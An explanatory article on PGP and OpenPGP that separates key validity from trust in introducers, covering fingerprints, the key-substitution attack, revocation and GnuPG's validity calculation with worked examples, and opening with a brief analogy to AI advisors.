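# Key validity and trust in introducers in PGP, and the same separation for AI advisors

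## Public keys, impostors and introducers

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), written by Philip Zimmermann and first released in 1991, is a program for encrypting and signing electronic messages. Its users sign one another's cryptographic keys to vouch for who owns them, and each user decides whose signatures to rely on, so no central office is needed to match keys to people. The resulting network is called the web of trust. Users must judge both whether a key belongs to the person it names and whether that person takes care when signing other people's keys. These two judgements are easy to confuse. A similar distinction applies to AI advisors. Knowing which system produced an answer does not settle whether the answer is sound, or whether the system would recommend good advisors when asked.

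PGP was the original software. OpenPGP is the open standard that grew out of it, so that programs by different makers can exchange keys and messages. *RFC 9580*, by Wouters, Huigens and colleagues, defines the standard's current form. It was published in July 2024 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues technical standards for the internet, and replaced RFC 4880. GNU Privacy Guard (GnuPG or GPG) is Werner Koch's free implementation of OpenPGP. According to *PGP Web of Trust*, an introduction on Linux.com, nearly all Linux distributions use it to check software packages before installing them. Sequoia-PGP is a separate implementation, listed as the affiliation of RFC 9580 co-author J. Winter in the January 2024 draft by Wouters and colleagues. Many people use the names PGP, OpenPGP and GPG interchangeably, which Charles University's course page *GNU Privacy Guard (GPG)*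 warns students about.

### Key pairs, encryption and signatures

In a conventional cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts the message, so the sender and receiver must first agree on it over a channel that is already safe. German Enigma operators, for instance, looked up each day's key in a code book. Large groups also need many keys. GnuPG's *The GNU Privacy Handbook* points out that n people who all want to write to each other privately need n(n−1)/2 keys, or 4,950 for a hundred people.

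Public-key cryptography avoids both problems. Each person generates a pair of related keys, gives the public key to anyone who wants it and keeps the private key secret, so a hundred people need only a hundred pairs. Knowing the public key does not help anyone work out the private one. The handbook compares a public key to an open safe. Anyone can put a document inside, shut the door and spin the lock, but only the holder of the private key has the combination.

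Public-key operations are slow, so OpenPGP software does not apply them to the whole message. When Bob writes to Alice, his program generates a random session key for that message, encrypts the text with a fast conventional cipher under a key derived from the session key, and encrypts the session key with Alice's public key. Alice's program recovers the session key with her private key and uses it to decrypt the text.

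To sign a message, Alice's program computes a hash of it, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the text, and uses her private key to produce a signature from that digest. Bob's program computes the digest of the text he received and uses Alice's public key to check it against the signature. If the check succeeds, someone with the matching private key made the signature and nobody has changed the text since.

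Zimmermann (1994) wrote in *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* that such a check proves who sent the message. It does so only if the public key Bob used is really the sender's, because the mathematics ties a message to a private key but doesn't identify the person who holds that key.

### What a key contains

In everyday use, a "PGP key" is a bundle containing a primary public key, usually some subordinate keys for particular tasks such as encryption, one or more names, and signatures that bind these parts together. Many OpenPGP developers call this bundle a certificate, the term used in other systems. Users store the keys they have collected in a file or database called a keyring.

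The name on a key is its user ID, normally the owner's name and email address. Whoever generates the key types it in, and the OpenPGP standard doesn't restrict what it contains. Their software then signs the user ID with the key's private half. This self-signature stops an outsider from altering the key unnoticed, for example by changing the email address so that messages go elsewhere. It doesn't show that the name is true, because an impostor can self-sign a false name just as easily.

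A fingerprint is a hash of the primary public key, short enough for people to compare. Version 4 keys, which are older but still common, have 160-bit fingerprints, usually written as 40 hexadecimal digits in groups of four. Version 6 keys, which RFC 9580 introduced, have 256-bit fingerprints. The hash covers the key material, its algorithm and its creation time, but not the user ID. Two keys that both carry Alice's name therefore have different fingerprints, and a careful user checks for that difference. Software also displays a shorter key ID, but different keys can share one, so it can't replace the fingerprint.

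A certification is a signature that covers a key and one of its user IDs together. Making one is colloquially called signing the key. The signer states her belief that the key belongs to the person named in the user ID, but she does not vouch for that person's character. Zimmermann told his readers that they could sign a sociopath's key without risking their credibility, provided they were completely sure it was his.

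It is harder to tell how thoroughly the signer checked. The standard has separate certification types for no check, a casual check and a substantial check, plus a generic type that doesn't specify. Wouters and colleagues observe that most programs issue the generic type and that few distinguish between the types. They defend the vagueness of these types because one person's casual check may be stricter than another's substantial one, and the recipient has the final say over validity, the conclusion that a key belongs to the owner it names.

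### The substitution attack

An attacker, whom cryptographers customarily call Mallory, can exploit the freedom to put any name on a key. The attack runs as follows.

1. Mallory generates a key pair and enters Alice's name and email address as the user ID.
2. He publishes the public key where people look for Alice's, or, if he controls the server, swaps it for hers.
3. Bob downloads the key, sees Alice's name and encrypts his letter to it.
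4. Mallory intercepts the letter and decrypts it with his own private key.
5. He encrypts the text again, this time to Alice's real key, and sends it on to her.

Alice receives a message that decrypts normally and Bob gets a sensible reply, so neither has any reason to suspect that Mallory read the message in between. Mallory can also sign messages in Alice's name, and Bob's program will report a good signature because it checks the signature with the key that Mallory supplied.

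The attack requires Mallory to intercept messages between Alice and Bob. If he only publishes the false key, Bob's letter reaches Alice but she cannot decrypt it, and they may discover the trick. In Zimmermann's version, the intruder has infiltrated an electronic bulletin board that both distributes keys and carries mail, so one break-in lets him replace keys and intercept messages. GnuPG's *Key Management* describes a variant in which the attacker replaces the genuine key on the victim's own keyring. A user who obtained the right key can therefore still be deceived later if someone tampers with the computer that stores it.

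Signing the letter would not by itself protect Bob. His program signs the text before encrypting it, so Mallory finds Bob's genuine signature inside and can pass it on intact. Wouters and colleagues recommend that signatures include the fingerprint of the intended recipient's key, to stop people from forwarding a signed message under false pretences. Bob's signature would then contain Mallory's fingerprint, and Alice's program could detect that it was not hers. But Mallory would already have read the letter, and he could remove the signature before forwarding it.

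The encryption worked as designed, and only Mallory, who held the matching private key, could decrypt what Bob sent. A longer key or a better algorithm would not have kept the letter from Mallory. Bob's mistake was to accept Mallory's claim that the key was Alice's because it had her name on it. The IETF's *OpenPGP Key Replacement* (2026) distinguishes an identity claim, which is any statement that a name belongs to a key, true or not, from an identity link, which is a claim that the receiving software accepts as true.

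### Checking a fingerprint directly

Bob can defeat Mallory by comparing fingerprints with Alice herself. In the procedure from GnuPG's *Exchanging keys*, he displays the fingerprint of the key he downloaded, and Alice reads out the fingerprint of her own key, in person or by telephone. If all the digits match, he has the right key. He then certifies it with his own key, which records the result and lets his software detect later tampering. Others may overhear the conversation, since a fingerprint reveals no secret, but Bob must be certain that he is talking to Alice.

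That condition is easy to meet with a friend whose voice he knows and hard to meet with a stranger. If Bob has never met Alice, he cannot tell whether a voice on the telephone is hers. GnuPG acknowledges that personal checking is awkward both for people one does not know and for large numbers of keys. If a hundred people all want to check each other's keys directly, they need one conversation for every pair, which is again 4,950. Direct checking therefore takes as many meetings and calls as the secret exchanges that public-key cryptography eliminated, although the meetings and calls need only be genuine, not confidential.

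People are not very good at comparing fingerprints either. Wouters and colleagues call the result of a manual check "dubious", citing the lack of evidence that most people can compare such strings precisely. They expect the longer version 6 fingerprints to make comparison harder, and they advise letting machines transfer and compare fingerprints wherever possible. That reduces copying errors, but Bob must still establish that the device at the other end is Alice's.

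### Relying on someone else's check

Most users will therefore have to accept some keys they have not checked themselves. Suppose Bob knows Carol and has compared fingerprints with her, and Carol has certified Alice's key. Bob downloads Alice's key with Carol's certification attached, and his program checks the certification with Carol's public key. Mallory cannot forge this certification for his false key because he does not have Carol's private key. Carol acts as an introducer if Bob relies on her certifications to decide which keys are valid. This can let him accept every key she has certified, including those of people he will never meet, after carefully checking only hers.

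The arrangement fails if Bob doesn't check that Carol's key is really hers. Mallory could create a second false key, this one in Carol's name, and use it to certify the false key in Alice's name. Every signature would verify, and Bob would have two false keys on his keyring instead of one. A chain of certifications has to start from a key whose owner Bob has confirmed by other means.

Certificate authorities also certify other people's keys, but they are designated organisations. In a hierarchy, higher authorities certify the keys of lower ones, and users accept keys whose chain of certifications leads back to one of the few authorities at the top. In a web of trust, any user may certify keys, and each user chooses which certifiers to rely on. Zimmermann preferred the web of trust for informal groups, but thought a central authority especially suitable for large institutions.

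Bob still has to decide whether to trust Carol as an introducer, because a certification that verifies shows only that Carol made it. She may have met Alice and compared every digit, or she may have downloaded the key from the same server that Bob used, seen the right name and signed it as a favour, in which case she could have certified Mallory's key. Her signature would look the same either way. Zimmermann considered signatures from trusted introducers enough for using a key, but he asked people to sign a key only if they knew firsthand whose it was. The software does not enforce this requirement.

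Bob has to make this judgement himself, from what he knows of Carol's honesty and her understanding of what signing a key involves. GnuPG does not use her certification to validate Alice's key until he has told the program that he trusts her as an introducer. If he trusts her only partially, Alice's key also needs certifications from other introducers before GnuPG treats it as valid.

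## Whose key is it, and does its owner certify carefully?

Zimmermann told PGP users to ask two questions about every key and warned them not to confuse the two. The first was "Does the key actually belong to whom it appears to belong?" and the second was "Does it belong to someone you can trust to certify other keys?" Zimmermann (1993), in *Re: Articulation of PGP point of view?*, posted this wording before the 1994 edition of his manual to the mailing list for Privacy Enhanced Mail, a competing standard built on a hierarchy of certificate authorities.

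PGP can calculate whether a key belongs to the person it names because the user's keyring holds the certifications and the keys needed to check them. It has no evidence of how carefully Carol checks a key before signing it. Bob has to supply that judgement himself, and PGP uses it to calculate the validity of the keys she has certified.

The calculation starts from the user's own key, which PGP identifies by finding the matching private key on the user's computer. PGP treats this key as valid without certification and treats the user as trusted to certify other keys.

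When Bob certifies Carol's key with his own, her key becomes valid for him, but this does not set her rating as an introducer. GnuPG initially sets this rating to unknown for every key the user doesn't own, and Bob has to change it himself. In the GnuPG handbook's example, a user has signed her friend Blake's key, and so regards it as valid, but doubts that he validates other people's keys properly. She would not accept a key on Blake's signature alone.

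### What other people can see

Bob's certification of Carol's key is meant for anyone who reads it. Carol can attach it to her key and collect more from other people, hoping that a stranger will trust at least one of the signers. Bob can also keep a certification to himself. Wouters and colleagues define a local certification, which marks a key as valid only in the signer's own software. Programs remove local certifications from keys they export or import. This suits someone who is confident enough to use a key but doesn't want others to rely on his check.

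Ratings of introducers normally stay on the user's own computer. PGP stored them on the user's keyring next to the keys, but left them out when the user copied a key for someone else, because Zimmermann regarded them as private opinions. The current standard provides a record for them called a Trust packet, and each program chooses its format. Wouters and colleagues advise programs not to send these packets to other users and to ignore any that do not come from a local keyring file. Without the second precaution, Mallory could attach a rating of full trust to his own key and hope Bob's program would adopt it. A user who wants to publish such a judgement can issue a trust signature, which certifies a key and also names its owner as an introducer.

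Abdul-Rahman points out in *The PGP Trust Model* that validity is also partly private, because the program derives it from the private ratings. Suppose only Carol has certified Alice's key, and Bob reveals that his program considers the key valid. If he hasn't checked it himself, Carol can conclude that he relies on her. Abdul-Rahman gives two reasons for the secrecy: it protects people's opinions of one another, and those opinions differ between users anyway.

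Bob can see which keys Carol has certified, but because trust ratings are secret, he can't see whether anyone relies on her certifications. Three of his colleagues may each have found out that she is careless and lowered her rating, but his software doesn't receive their ratings, so they have to tell him directly.

### What introducer trust measures

When a GnuPG user edits a rating, the program displays a question about how far the user trusts this person "to correctly verify other users' keys". It suggests examples of what that involves, such as looking at passports and checking fingerprints from different sources. The four possible answers have these meanings in the handbook:

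- **Unknown:** the user knows nothing about the owner's judgement in signing keys.
- **Not trusted:** the user knows that the owner signs keys improperly.
- **Marginal:** the owner understands what signing a key implies and validates keys properly before signing them.
- **Full:** the owner understands key signing so well that her signature is as good as the user's own.

Trusting someone as an introducer means trusting only that they certify keys carefully. Zimmermann and Jon Callas, a co-author of the previous OpenPGP standard, later illustrated this with two acquaintances. Carol is a dear friend of the user but certifies carelessly, while Fran is a pedant he dislikes who certifies well. The user should trust Fran as an introducer and not Carol. He might lend Carol money or leave his children with her, but that has no bearing on whether she compares every digit of a fingerprint.

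Neither judgement about a key covers its owner's professional work. Abdul-Rahman describes a researcher who wants to buy data from a supplier she has never met. Two introducers whom she fully trusts have certified the supplier's key, so she is confident that it is his. She still asks for a sample before subscribing, because a valid key doesn't show that he is competent or honest as a supplier. He signs the sample, so she can use his key to confirm that it came from him.

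Introducer trust is narrow, but it covers both integrity and competence, meaning how well a person understands key management and how sensibly they sign. Zimmermann asked users to consider both, but the program has only one rating for them. GnuPG's definitions mostly describe competence, and "signs keys improperly" fits a confused certifier as well as a corrupt one.

A single rating makes some sense, because Bob needs to know how much weight to give a certification, and an incompetent or dishonest certifier can mislead him. But the two faults call for different precautions. An honest but careless certifier makes mistakes with whichever keys she fails to check, and Bob may be able to correct this by showing her how to compare fingerprints. A competent but dishonest certifier can certify a hundred keys correctly and lie about the one that someone has paid him to falsify. Neither his good record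 nor lessons in checking fingerprints will protect Bob from that lie.

Bob can give both people the same low rating, but the rating doesn't record why. If he hears a year later that one of them has taken a course on key signing, he has to remember which fault he had in mind to know whether the news is relevant. Two separate ratings would record the reason, but users would have to give twice as many opinions about people they may hardly know.

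### Four combinations

A key may or may not be valid, and Bob may or may not trust its owner as an introducer. The table has one person for each combination. The sociopath comes from Zimmermann's manual and Fran from his work with Callas; Hugo and Ivan are illustrations.

| Person | Is the key valid for Bob? | Does Bob trust the owner as an introducer? | What Bob can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fran, whose fingerprint Bob has checked | Yes | Yes | Write to her and rely on her certifications |
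| The sociopath, whose fingerprint Bob has checked | Yes | No | Write to him and recognise his signatures, but not rely on his certifications |
| Hugo, a careful certifier whose key Bob has only downloaded | No | Yes | Nothing yet with this key, until he has grounds to believe it is Hugo's |
| Ivan, a stranger whose key Bob found on a server | No | No | Nothing yet with this key |

Zimmermann's reason for certifying even a sociopath's key was that other people would accept the key as the sociopath's without trusting him. They may have good reason to want that assurance, for example to establish that a threat was signed with his key.

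Hugo's case is easier to get wrong. Suppose he runs a computer club, and Bob has seen him turn away people who could not prove who they were. Bob downloads a key with Hugo's name on it and immediately gives its owner full introducer trust. Bob's opinion of Hugo is reasonable, but he has recorded it against a key that might be Mallory's. If it is, Mallory could use it to vouch for other false keys.

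PGP blocked this route. Abdul-Rahman found that version 2.6.3i ignored certifications made by a key that was not completely valid, even if the user had rated its owner as trusted. He inferred this from the program's behavior and did not confirm it with the programmers, but GnuPG's handbook gives the same rule that only a fully valid key can help validate others. Bob's rating of Hugo therefore has no effect until Bob validates Hugo's key, either by comparing fingerprints with him or by obtaining enough certifications from other introducers. The rating then takes effect at once, and every key Hugo has certified may become valid too.

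In Ivan's case, "not valid" means only that Bob lacks adequate grounds for believing the key is Ivan's. He has found nothing wrong with it, and it may well be Ivan's. Likewise, an unknown rating doesn't mean that Bob thinks badly of Ivan.

### The gullible friend

Zimmermann argued that trust is "not necessarily transferable", so someone who accepts Fran's certifications need not accept those of the people Fran trusts. He had a gullible friend whom he trusted not to lie. The friend trusted the President not to lie, but that didn't mean Zimmermann did. Likewise, he wrote, if he trusts Alice's signature on a key and Alice trusts Charlie's, he does not have to trust Charlie's.

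Zimmermann's example of one such friend is enough to refute the rule that trust always carries over from one person to the next. It doesn't show that trust never carries over, and he didn't claim that it does.

The example also relies on the friend's gullibility. Zimmermann trusted the friend to be honest about what he believed, but the friend's confidence in the President came from his judgement of other people, which Zimmermann had already called poor. If the friend had been a shrewd observer of politicians, his confidence would have been some evidence in the President's favour. One can therefore accept the argument and still take advice on whom to believe from someone who judges character well.

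For keys, the distinction is between checking identities and judging how well others check them. Alice may check passports and fingerprints carefully without ever having asked how Charlie checks them. Bob's trust in her as an introducer covers only her own checks. If he also wants her to choose introducers for him, he needs a reason to think she is good at that, and he must grant her that authority separately.

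Bob also cannot see whether Alice trusts Charlie, because her ratings in PGP are private. He can see only that she has certified Charlie's key, and she could have certified the sociopath's key too. If Bob read her certification as a recommendation of Charlie, he would be confusing the question of whose key it is with the question of whether its owner certifies carefully.

In his 1993 post, Zimmermann explained how PGP applied this to a chain of keys. The user signs Alice's key, Alice signs Bob's, and Bob signs Charlie's. PGP accepts Charlie's key only if the user has said he directly trusts both Alice and Bob as introducers. The user doesn't have to sign Bob's key, because Alice's signature shows that it belongs to Bob.

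Abdul-Rahman suspected that PGP worked like this, but he went too far in concluding that every introducer except the last in the chain would then be redundant. Alice is redundant only if the user has another way of knowing that Bob's key is really his. Zimmermann thought this likely in practice, since someone who trusted Bob as an introducer would probably have signed his key too. If the user hasn't signed it, then without Alice's signature he would trust Bob but have no valid key for him. The chain thus passes on beliefs about who owns which key, but the user must decide for himself whether to trust each introducer.

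### Two meanings of "trust"

PGP's vocabulary makes these distinctions harder to follow. Zimmermann warned readers never to "trust a public key" from a bulletin board unless someone they trusted had signed it. The key and the signer need different kinds of trust, but he used one verb for both. A footnote in GnuPG's handbook says that the program "overloads" the word, and that the handbook will use "trust" only for trust in a key's owner and "validity" for the belief that a key belongs to the person it names. People also call trust in the owner "owner-trust" to distinguish it from validity.

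Even so, the handbook uses "fully trusted key" for a key whose owner is a fully trusted introducer. A newcomer could easily take the phrase to mean a valid key. The program output in the handbook is no clearer. For Blake's key it displays "trust: q/f". The first letter is Blake's rating as an introducer, and the second is the validity of his key. When the user raises his rating to marginal, the display changes to "trust: m/f", while the key remains fully valid.

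The two scales also share a grade name. In Abdul-Rahman's account of PGP, "marginal" and "complete" are degrees of validity, while "marginal" and "full" are degrees of introducer trust. A marginally valid key has some support, but not enough for the program to accept it. A marginally trusted introducer's certifications count for less than a fully trusted one's. Blake can be a marginally trusted introducer even if his key is completely valid, and Hugo can be fully trusted as an introducer while his key is only marginally valid.

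### When someone steals a key

Things can go wrong with the key or with the person. If a thief copies Fran's private key and passphrase, her judgement is as good as before, but her key no longer shows that a signature is hers. She should issue a revocation, a signed notice that tells other people's programs to stop using the key.

A revocation can state its reason. According to Wouters and colleagues, if the owner revokes a key because someone has compromised it, all signatures made with it are suspect, but if she has only replaced or retired it, old signatures remain valid. OpenPGP developers call these "hard" and "soft" revocations. *Re: I-D Action*, a message to the IETF's OpenPGP mailing list, proposed defining hard revocations to include those that state no reason.

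Here is an illustration. Bob has certified Fran's key and fully trusts her as an introducer.

1. In March, Fran checks Greg's passport and fingerprint and certifies his key.
2. In June, the thief copies her private key. He creates a false key in Heidi's name, certifies it as Fran and dates the certification February.
3. In July, Fran discovers the theft and publishes a revocation that gives compromise as the reason.
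4. Bob's program receives the revocation and stops using Fran's key. Her certifications of both Greg's key and "Heidi's" are now suspect.

Greg's key loses Fran's support even though she certified it properly. Bob cannot use dates to tell the genuine certification from the false one, because whoever makes a signature chooses its date. He has to check Greg's key again or find another introducer for it. If Fran had moved to a new key in July without a theft, her certification of Greg's key would still count.

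The theft of Fran's key needn't lower Bob's opinion of her, unless it shows that she is careless with her own key. Once she has generated a new key, Bob checks its fingerprint with her and certifies it. He must also re-enter his rating of her, because the program stores the rating with the key even though it is about Fran.

Only the holder of a private key can normally revoke the corresponding public key. Bob can't revoke Fran's key, and Fran can't either if she has lost her only copy of the private key. In 1994, Zimmermann could only suggest that such owners ask other people to "disable" the key on their own keyrings. Disabling a key stopped PGP from encrypting to it and added a warning when PGP checked its signatures. Wouters and colleagues recommend that owners who want someone else to be able to revoke their key give that person a revocation signature in advance.

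The notice also has to reach people. Zimmermann admitted that PGP had no central list of compromised keys, so owners had to spread the word and hope that everyone heard. Until Bob's program receives Fran's revocation, it will keep accepting the thief's certifications. The IETF's now-expired draft *Revocation in OpenPGP* (2025) still calls the standard's revocation mechanisms "imperfect, not fully understood" and less widely implemented than they could be.

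### When an introducer is careless

Carol's private key is safe, but Bob learns that she has been signing keys she downloaded from a server because the names looked right. Bob should lower his rating of her as an introducer, and GnuPG can then recalculate which keys are valid. Her key should not be revoked, since it still belongs to her. Suppose Bob had trusted her fully and now marks her as not trusted, and his keyring contains these four keys.

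| Key | Grounds for accepting it before | Result after Bob lowers Carol's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Carol's | Bob checked it himself | Still valid |
| Alice's | Carol's certification only | No longer valid |
| Dave's | Certifications from Carol and from Fran, whom Bob fully trusts | Still valid, through Fran |
| Grace's | Alice's certification only; Bob fully trusts Alice as an introducer | No longer valid |

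Grace's key is no longer valid, although Bob has not changed his opinion of Grace or Alice. Alice's certification counted only while her key was valid, and that depended on Carol. Both keys may still be genuine. If Bob compares fingerprints with Alice and certifies her key himself, both keys become valid again. If he had lowered Carol's rating only to marginal, the result would have depended on how many other introducers supported each key.

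Bob has changed only his own reliance on Carol, and nobody else learns of it. Carol's certifications remain on Alice's key for everyone to see, and other people who trust Carol will continue to accept the key.

Bob would mislead others if he revoked his certification of Carol's key to show that he disapproves of her careless signing. Anyone may revoke a certification they have made, and it then no longer counts in validity calculations. Wouters and colleagues explain that revoking it means the signer no longer believes that the name and the key belong together. The IETF's *draft dkg openpgp revocation 02*, a version of the expired draft on revocation, lists two possible meanings: that the signer believes someone has compromised the key, or that its owner no longer controls the identity. Neither is true of Carol. People who had relied on Bob's certification to write to her could lose their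 grounds for accepting a key that is really hers, and they would learn nothing about how carelessly she signs.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If Bob responded to the theft of Fran's key only by lowering her rating, his program would stop relying on the thief's certifications but would still treat the stolen key as Fran's. Bob could keep sending her encrypted letters, and the thief could read any he intercepted.

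## How marginal and full trust make a key valid

When Bob changes Carol's rating, his program recalculates which keys on his keyring are valid. It starts with his own key and works outwards in rounds. In each round it counts the certifications from keys it has already found valid and whose owners Bob trusts as introducers. A key with enough of these certifications becomes valid, and in the next round the program also considers the certifications its owner has made.

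### The calculation

The source code of GnuPG sets out the procedure in eight steps. In simplified form:

```
signers = my own keys (valid from the start)

repeat up to DEPTH_LIMIT times:
    for each remaining key, skipping revoked and expired ones:
        for each user ID on that key:
            for each certification of it by a key in signers:
                signer is me:                   full = FULL_NEEDED
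                I trust the signer fully:       full = full + 1
                I trust the signer marginally:  marginal = marginal + 1

            if full >= FULL_NEEDED or marginal >= MARGINAL_NEEDED:
                the user ID is fully valid
            else if full > 0 or marginal > 0:
                the user ID is marginally valid

    signers = keys that became fully valid in this round
    stop if there are none
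```

GnuPG starts both counts at zero for each user ID and carries them over from one round to the next, so it adds a marginal certification that a key receives in the second round to one it receives in the third. Bob's own certification is always enough, however high he sets the thresholds. An introducer he has not rated, or has marked as not trusted, doesn't change either count.

GnuPG calculates validity for each user ID separately. Suppose Carol's key has her home and work addresses, and Bob's introducers have certified only the home address, so the work address remains unconfirmed. GnuPG can still include her key among the signers in the next round, because one fully valid user ID is enough to establish whose key it is, and she certifies other people with the key as a whole.

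PGP did the same work in a different order. According to *Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2* (1993), a description of PGP's file formats for programmers, when a key became fully valid, the program looked for certifications from that key before it returned to the others. It did this in a separate maintenance pass and stored the results, so it didn't have to check every certification each time someone sent a message.

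GnuPG prints a line of figures for each round. A user in *placing trust in imported keys* (2013), a mailing-list exchange, posted two such lines. The first round began with eight keys that had ultimate trust, the rating for a user's own keys. They had certified 25 others, all of which were valid in the second round. The user had rated 20 of those keys' owners as marginal introducers and one as full. In the second round, GnuPG found only one key with certifications from this group. No new key became valid, or GnuPG would have printed a line for a third round. The user's 21 ratings therefore added no valid keys. Ratings help only if the people rated have certified keys on the user's keyring.

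### Separate fields for separate judgements

PGP 2.2 stored its conclusions in three fields on the public keyring.

| Field | Follows | What it records | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWNERTRUST | Each key | How far the user trusts the owner to certify other keys | The user's answer to a question |
| KEYLEGIT | Each user ID | Whether the key belongs to the person named | PGP's calculation |
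| SIGTRUST | Each certification | How much the certification counts | A copy of the signer's OWNERTRUST |

PGP 2.2 used the older names OWNERTRUST for introducer trust and KEYLEGIT for validity. KEYLEGIT could be complete while OWNERTRUST was empty, but PGP didn't let the user set OWNERTRUST until KEYLEGIT was complete. It then asked whether the user would always trust the key's owner to certify other public keys. The user could answer yes, no, usually or "I don't know".

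Bob therefore could not have rated Hugo in PGP 2.2 before validating the key with Hugo's name on it. Later programs let users record a rating before the key is valid, but still don't use the rating until it is. When GnuPG runs the calculation interactively, it prompts the user for missing ratings at the start of each round, and only for keys that have just become valid.

Because PGP copied the signer's rating to each certification, all of an introducer's certifications counted equally. The designers considered letting users make exceptions for particular keys, since someone may be a good certifier in general and still have a motive to lie about one person. In their sample prompt, the user has to say whether they trust Oliver North, a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, to certify the key of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. *Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2* marks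 this feature as not implemented, and GnuPG's calculation also uses one rating for everything an introducer certifies.

### Thresholds and depth limits

Zimmermann (1994), in *PGP User's Guide, Volume II*, described the thresholds as a way of "tuning PGP's skepticism". The user can change all of them. These are the defaults:

| Setting | PGP 2.6.2 | GnuPG handbook | Current GnuPG manual |
|---|---|---|---|
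| Certifications needed from full introducers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certifications needed from marginal introducers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Depth limit as the program expresses it | 4 (minimum 0, maximum 8) | 5 | 5 |
| Most certifications in a path from the user to a key | 5 | 5 | 5 |

PGP and GnuPG have the same depth limit but count it differently. PGP's CERT_DEPTH counts the layers of introducers between the user and the key. At 0 there are no introducers, and Bob has to certify every key himself. At 1 he may use introducers, but must certify each of their keys himself. Four layers of introducers allow a path of five certifications, which is also GnuPG's limit. The two programs do differ in the default number of marginal introducers they require, so a key with two marginal certifications is fully valid in PGP 2.6.2 but only marginally valid in GnuPG.

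Some users wanted tighter limits. *How does trust work?* (Matthias Bruestle, 2000) explains the calculation using PGP 2 settings of four marginal introducers and a depth of 2, which permits a path of at most three certifications.

The calculation accounts for distance only through the depth limit. A key five certifications away from Bob gets the same "fully valid" result as one he checked himself, although each additional introducer could have made a mistake. GnuPG's handbook describes a choice between several short paths and a few long ones. Several short paths give a stronger guarantee, but the user must personally certify more keys to create them.

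### Points and mixtures

Zimmermann's manual described PGP's calculation as a weighted score, in which two marginal introducers were as credible as one full introducer. He and Callas later used such a score to explain the web of trust. With PGP 2.6.2's defaults, a certification from a full introducer counts for two points, one from a marginal introducer counts for one, and a key needs two points to be valid. With GnuPG's defaults, a full introducer's certification counts for three points, a marginal introducer's counts for one, and a key needs three.

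A point system can be constructed for other thresholds too. Let F be the number of full certifications needed and M the number of marginal ones. Give each full certification M points and each marginal certification F points, with a pass mark of F × M. A key with f full and m marginal certifications is then valid if

M × f + F × m ≥ F × M.

GnuPG doesn't add the two kinds together in this way. It compares each count with its own threshold, so a key is fully valid only if

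f ≥ F or m ≥ M.

At the default settings, the two rules always give the same result. F is 1, so a single full certification satisfies either rule, and without one there are only marginal certifications to count. Daniel Kahn Gillmor (2025), in *GnuPG Web-of-Trust calculations based on trust-signatures don't add up (T7611)*, assumed that one full certification plus one marginal certification makes a key fully valid, then realised that he had never tested this. The code does treat such a key as fully valid at the defaults, but the full certification is enough by itself.

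The two rules give different results if Bob requires two full introducers or three marginal ones. Suppose one full introducer and two marginal introducers have certified a key. Under the point system, the key scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, more than the 6 it needs to be valid. GnuPG counts the two kinds of certification separately, and the key has too few of either, so it is only marginally valid.

This means that trusting an introducer more can make a key lose its full validity. Suppose instead that all three introducers are marginal, which makes the key fully valid. Bob then raises one introducer's rating to full. The marginal count falls to two and the full count rises only to one, so the key is no longer fully valid. Such cases can arise when a user raises the number of full introducers needed.

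PGP's documents give conflicting evidence on whether PGP added marginal and full trust together. The phrase "weighted score" suggests that it did, but *Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2* lists the two thresholds as alternatives, as in GnuPG. The difference doesn't matter with PGP 2.6.2's defaults, because one full introducer is enough to make a key valid.

### Seven people and five settings

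GnuPG's handbook works through a web of seven people from Alice's point of view. She accepts a key with certifications from one full introducer or two marginal ones, and allows a path of at most three certifications. The handbook's results imply that the following people have certified one another's keys:

- Alice has certified Blake's and Dharma's keys.
- Blake has certified Chloe's.
- Dharma has certified Chloe's and Francis's.
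- Chloe has certified Francis's and Elena's.
- Elena has certified Geoff's.

For example, Chloe's key becomes valid when Alice fully trusts Dharma and trusts nobody else, so Dharma must have certified it. The key also becomes valid when Alice trusts Blake and Dharma marginally. Marginal trust requires two certifications, so Blake must have certified it too.

The certifications stay the same throughout. Only Alice's ratings change, and anyone not listed in the first column is unrated.

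| Alice's introducers | Fully valid keys | Marginally valid keys |
|---|---|---|
| Dharma (full) | Blake, Chloe, Dharma, Francis | None |
| Blake, Dharma (marginal) | Blake, Chloe, Dharma | Francis |
| Chloe, Dharma (marginal) | Blake, Dharma | Chloe, Francis |
| Blake, Chloe, Dharma (marginal) | Blake, Chloe, Dharma, Francis | Elena |
| Blake, Chloe, Elena (full) | Blake, Chloe, Dharma, Elena, Francis | None |

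The handbook's table leaves Dharma out of the last row. This must be a slip, because according to the text, Alice certified Blake's and Dharma's keys herself, so both are always fully valid.

**Alice fully trusts Dharma.** The first round validates Blake's and Dharma's keys. In the second, Dharma's certifications are enough to validate Chloe's and Francis's keys. Chloe has certified Elena's key, but Alice hasn't rated Chloe, so Elena's key gets no support and the calculation ends.

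**When Blake and Dharma are marginally trusted**, Chloe's key is fully valid because both of them have certified it. Dharma and Chloe have certified Francis's key, but only Dharma's certification counts because Chloe has no trust rating, so Francis's key is marginally valid.

**Chloe and Dharma marginally trusted.** Alice now trusts both people who certified Francis's key, but only Dharma's certification counts, and the key needs two marginal ones. Chloe's own key is only marginally valid, because Dharma's certification is the only one that counts for it while Blake is unrated. GnuPG doesn't use a marginally valid key to validate others.

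When Alice marginally trusts Blake as well as Chloe and Dharma, Chloe's key gains its second marginal certification. It becomes fully valid in the second round, so Chloe's certifications count in the third. Francis's key already had a marginal certification from Dharma, so Chloe's makes it fully valid. Elena's key has only Chloe's, so it becomes marginally valid. Alice's trust in Blake therefore changes the validity of Francis's and Elena's keys, though he certified neither.

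**Alice fully trusts Blake, Chloe and Elena.** Blake's certification validates Chloe's key in the second round, and Chloe's certifications validate Elena's and Francis's keys in the third. Elena has certified Geoff's key, but it does not become valid because it is four certifications from Alice and the limit is three.

GnuPG's defaults would change two of these results. A limit of five would make Geoff's key valid in the last setting. Requiring three marginal introducers instead of two would leave Chloe's and Francis's keys only marginally valid in the fourth setting, and Elena's key with no support.

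### Marginally valid keys

Chloe's certification fails in the third setting for the same reason Hugo's did: her key is not fully valid. *Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2* calls a marginally valid key "totally useless for certifying other keys".

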